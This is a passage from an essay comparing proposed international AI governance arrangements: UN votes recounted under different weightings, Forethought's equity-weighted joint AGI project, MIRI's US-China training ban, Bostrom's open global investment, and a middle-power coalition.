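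UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A UN advisory body had found that 118 of the 193 UN members, mostly developing countries, took no part in seven major AI governance initiatives, according to Mills's *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026). The new organisation has ten African founders, which narrows that gap a little.

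The organisation gives those countries little protection from harm. Most AI computing capacity is in the United States, and the organisation can't bind a government that hasn't joined. I would be surprised if the United States joined a body based in Shanghai. The organisation could in principle restrain Chinese developers, but Xinhua reports that its aims are to promote cooperation and "healthy and orderly" development, with no mention of a power to inspect or block a model.

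### The UN forum and its voting rules

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, along with the scientific panel on AI. Governments and other interested groups meet once a year for up to two days under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The first co-chairs were El Salvador, a developing country, and Estonia, a developed one.

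This arrangement includes the most people of the three and has the least power. Governments also gain little from a seat if they can't afford to use it. In November 2026, Zambia complained that nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue.

Each member of the General Assembly has one vote. Most proposals need a majority of the yes and no votes, and important questions need two thirds. Money still matters slightly, because a member that falls two years behind on its contributions can lose its vote. Resolutions on subjects such as AI aren't binding, so a strong state that loses a vote can carry on as before.

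### Two UN votes, counted four ways

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members didn't vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

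The second vote was much closer. In November the Second Committee, the Assembly's committee on economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), gives 42. Abstentions don't count as votes, so by either figure the draft won 58%, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

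A complete recount would need every country's vote, and these accounts give only some. But knowing who the opponents were is enough to settle several of the results. In February there were only two opponents. In November, EconoTimes reports objections from the United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and votes against from Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway. If all 27 EU members and the other objectors voted no, as their statements suggest, these countries account for 36 of the 57 no votes.

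| Measure | Share held by the two opponents in February | Share held by the 36 likely opponents in November |
|---|---|---|
| UN members | 1% | 19% |
| Population | 4% | 13% |
| GDP, at market exchange rates | 26% | 56% |
| AI computing power | 72% | 72% to 90% |

If votes were weighted by population, the panel would be approved whichever countries the 117 supporters were. Even the 117 least populous countries have roughly 500 million people, against about 350 million in the United States and Paraguay. The panel would very probably be approved under weighting by GDP too. China and the EU, which spoke in its favour either directly or through groups, produce about a third of the world's GDP, so their votes alone would outweigh the American one. Under weighting by computing power, the panel would be rejected, because all its supporters together have at most 28% of the world's total.

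The Russian draft would have lost if votes had been weighted by computing power or GDP, but the GDP result depends on how GDP is measured. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries reduces the 36 opponents' share from 56% to about 37%, and the result then depends on countries whose votes the reports don't give. Those missing votes also make the result by population uncertain. China and India each have more people than the 36 opponents combined, so if both voted yes, the draft would almost certainly have won by population.

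If countries were weighted by computing power, the US government would have 72% of the weight and would decide both votes alone, as the ground-floor owner did in the apartment building.

None of these counts measures what people wanted. A count by population puts every American on the losing side in February, including those who would like more scientific advice on AI. In November, North Korea and Belarus co-sponsored the Russian draft, which states that human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system. A count by population treats all 26 million North Koreans as supporters of that statement. They may be, but their government's vote is not evidence that they are.

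The votes were also about different things. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections to the Russian draft mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had properly begun. Canada, Australia and the EU had welcomed the scientific panel in February, though New Zealand wasn't named among those that did. The 57 votes therefore don't measure opposition to a UN role in AI. Mexico voted for the draft but asked other countries to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue, which is close to what some opponents wanted.

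### How far 52% of the votes would go

The proposals for new bodies are more ambitious. They differ in who decides, and also in what happens when the deciders can't agree:

| Proposal | Who decides | What happens if they can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries that own equity in a joint project | The project deploys nothing new |
| Ban on superintelligence | The United States and China | The ban continues |
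| Open global investment | Company boards, shareholders and the host government | Companies may carry on within existing law |
| Coalition of middle powers | The coalition's members | The United States and China carry on |

Forethought calls its proposed joint project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. Members would agree not to train frontier systems for AI research outside the project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Together they have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought concedes that this membership is unrepresentative and adds, "We aren't happy about this". China could join later but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse.

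Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier systems without permission and don't attack members, would share 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions need two thirds of both the votes and the founders, so the United States could block any of them but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

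This limits American power. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the Netherlands, with about 90 million people between them, could together stop a major decision. Countries outside the founding group have no such protection. The nine founders hold 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need, so if they all agreed, they could make any major decision even if every other country objected.

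Companies could buy equity but not vote, so if only voting equity counts towards the total, each share a company buys raises the American percentage. The 10% allotted free to countries in good standing may not carry votes either. The governing board would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment, and the free allotment would give India only about 1% of the equity and Malawi about 0.04%.

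| Who buys the 23% on sale | US share if countries in good standing vote | US share if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52% | 58% |
| Companies and individuals | 68% | 78% |

In the bottom row, the United States would have two thirds of the votes, so only the founders' condition would stop it from making major decisions alone. Forethought's summary includes that condition, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out. This is probably an oversight, and it could be fixed by restoring the condition or by counting all equity in the total.

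The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make it work) and how to enforce the treaty. Requiring a two-thirds vote for deployment protects outsiders somewhat, because a model can't be deployed unless many members support it. But the same rule makes outsiders less safe when it applies to enforcement, because the United States could block action against an American company that broke the treaty. Members would also need the project's approval to train a very large model of their own, defined as one that takes more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. These approvals aren't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently grant them alone.

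Forethought's proposal combines voting with physical and technical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights, if that proves technically possible, and divide them so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. If these safeguards worked, a government would gain much less by seizing the data centres on its own territory. They may protect the project better than any voting rule, because they don't require the strongest member to obey a vote it has lost.

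Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its models, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. They couldn't enforce the promise. In the three-state example, A and B together could approve the risky deployment even under a two-thirds rule, and C would bear the harm.

Forethought expects the United States to join the project for the money, foreign talent and secure supply of chips, and because it would entrench the American lead. How much each reason matters depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity did, sharing the cost may be the main attraction. If they expect it to start improving itself very quickly, they will accept much higher costs, and their allies will make more serious threats to avoid being left behind. Forethought considers the first outlook more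 likely but thinks the second would make a joint project easier to create.

### A ban run by two governments

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft ban on large training runs, the governing council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. A majority would require both, so either government could veto any change. The draft limits training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty.

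The outcome depends mostly on the default, which keeps the ban in force if the council can't agree, although either government could still leave. The ban protects people in every country from a superintelligent system that nobody can control, whether or not their governments had a say. When a disaster would kill everyone, people inside and outside the council have largely the same interests.

Countries' interests coincide less on how much to give up for safety. Suppose a catastrophe would make each person 1,000 units worse off. A ban would deprive a typical American of 10 units of benefits and a typical Malawian of 50, because AI doctors and teachers would help most where there are few human ones. The ban would then benefit the American overall if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point, but the Malawian only if it reduced it by more than 5. If the reduction is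 3 points, the council would impose a ban that Malawians have good reason to oppose, and their government might face economic sanctions if it refused to comply. If the reduction is 20 points, Malawians would have good reason to welcome the ban.

The ban also wouldn't touch harm from systems below the limit, including surveillance and much of the job loss that existing AI may cause.

Whether the two governments would sign depends mostly on whether both come to fear superintelligence. A president who hesitates over guardrails to stay ahead is far from accepting a ban. If only one government were afraid, then under Nash's model it would probably have to offer the other a lot in return for signing.

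### Shares for anyone who can afford them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a model he calls open global investment. Private companies would develop AGI, investors around the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate them, with international agreements to reassure everyone else. Foreigners would then share in the profits without first having to negotiate a new world body.

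This has the best chance of getting American support because it changes the least. It also avoids giving one government direct ownership of the most powerful systems.

But if people have to buy shares to get a vote, most of the votes will go to the rich. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth, so if shareholdings matched wealth, they would have about 2% of the votes. They could have even less influence than that, since some technology companies issue special shares that let the founders outvote everyone else. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, though a poor government would have to take the money from schools or clinics.

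Owning shares also gives investors little reason to prevent harm to other people. A translator in Manila who owns one share might gain $5 from a system that costs her $5,000 in lost work. But a large pension fund owns part of the whole economy, so it would have a reason to vote for caution if an AI company's carelessness threatened the banks and power companies in its portfolio. Harm that didn't reduce the value of its investments would not affect its vote. For protection from that harm, outsiders would depend on the host government's regulators, who answer to voters in one country.

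### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Germany, which can't match the United States or China in AI but have something that both want. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, because they would get better terms together than separately. The eight founders of Forethought's project other than the United States would be natural members, and they have about 5% of the world's people.

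The coalition's strongest asset is the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The coalition could also build a rival project, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI", after the aircraft maker that European governments backed against American competitors. The project would start far behind in computing power.

Nash's formula gives a rough value for such threats. Suppose the United States has a fallback of 40 units, which produced the 70–30 split earlier. If the coalition could cut that fallback to 20 by withholding machines, without losing anything itself, the split would become 60–40. The coalition's eight members would gain 10 units in total, or 1.25 each if they shared them equally.

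The plan is weak because the United States would lose 10 units, so it could offer the Netherlands 2 units to keep selling the machines and still be much better off. To survive, a coalition would have to give its most important suppliers a larger share, which means weighting its own members by bargaining power.

Even a small cut in the American vote, from 52% to 49%, would be worth asking for, because Washington would then need at least one partner for every ordinary decision. Countries outside the group would gain only indirectly. Eight governments are more likely than one to include one that objects to harming outsiders, but Washington might still easily find a partner that doesn't object, as A could against C in the three-state example.

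A coalition could also act without the strongest states, as middle powers did when they negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. About 160 countries belong to it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Members have destroyed tens of millions of mines under the treaty. In 2025, however, five members near Russia decided to leave because they no longer felt safe without the weapons. A similar AI treaty would have a harder task than the mine treaty, which many countries could advance by giving up their own mines. Nearly all the most capable AI developers are in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to stay out.
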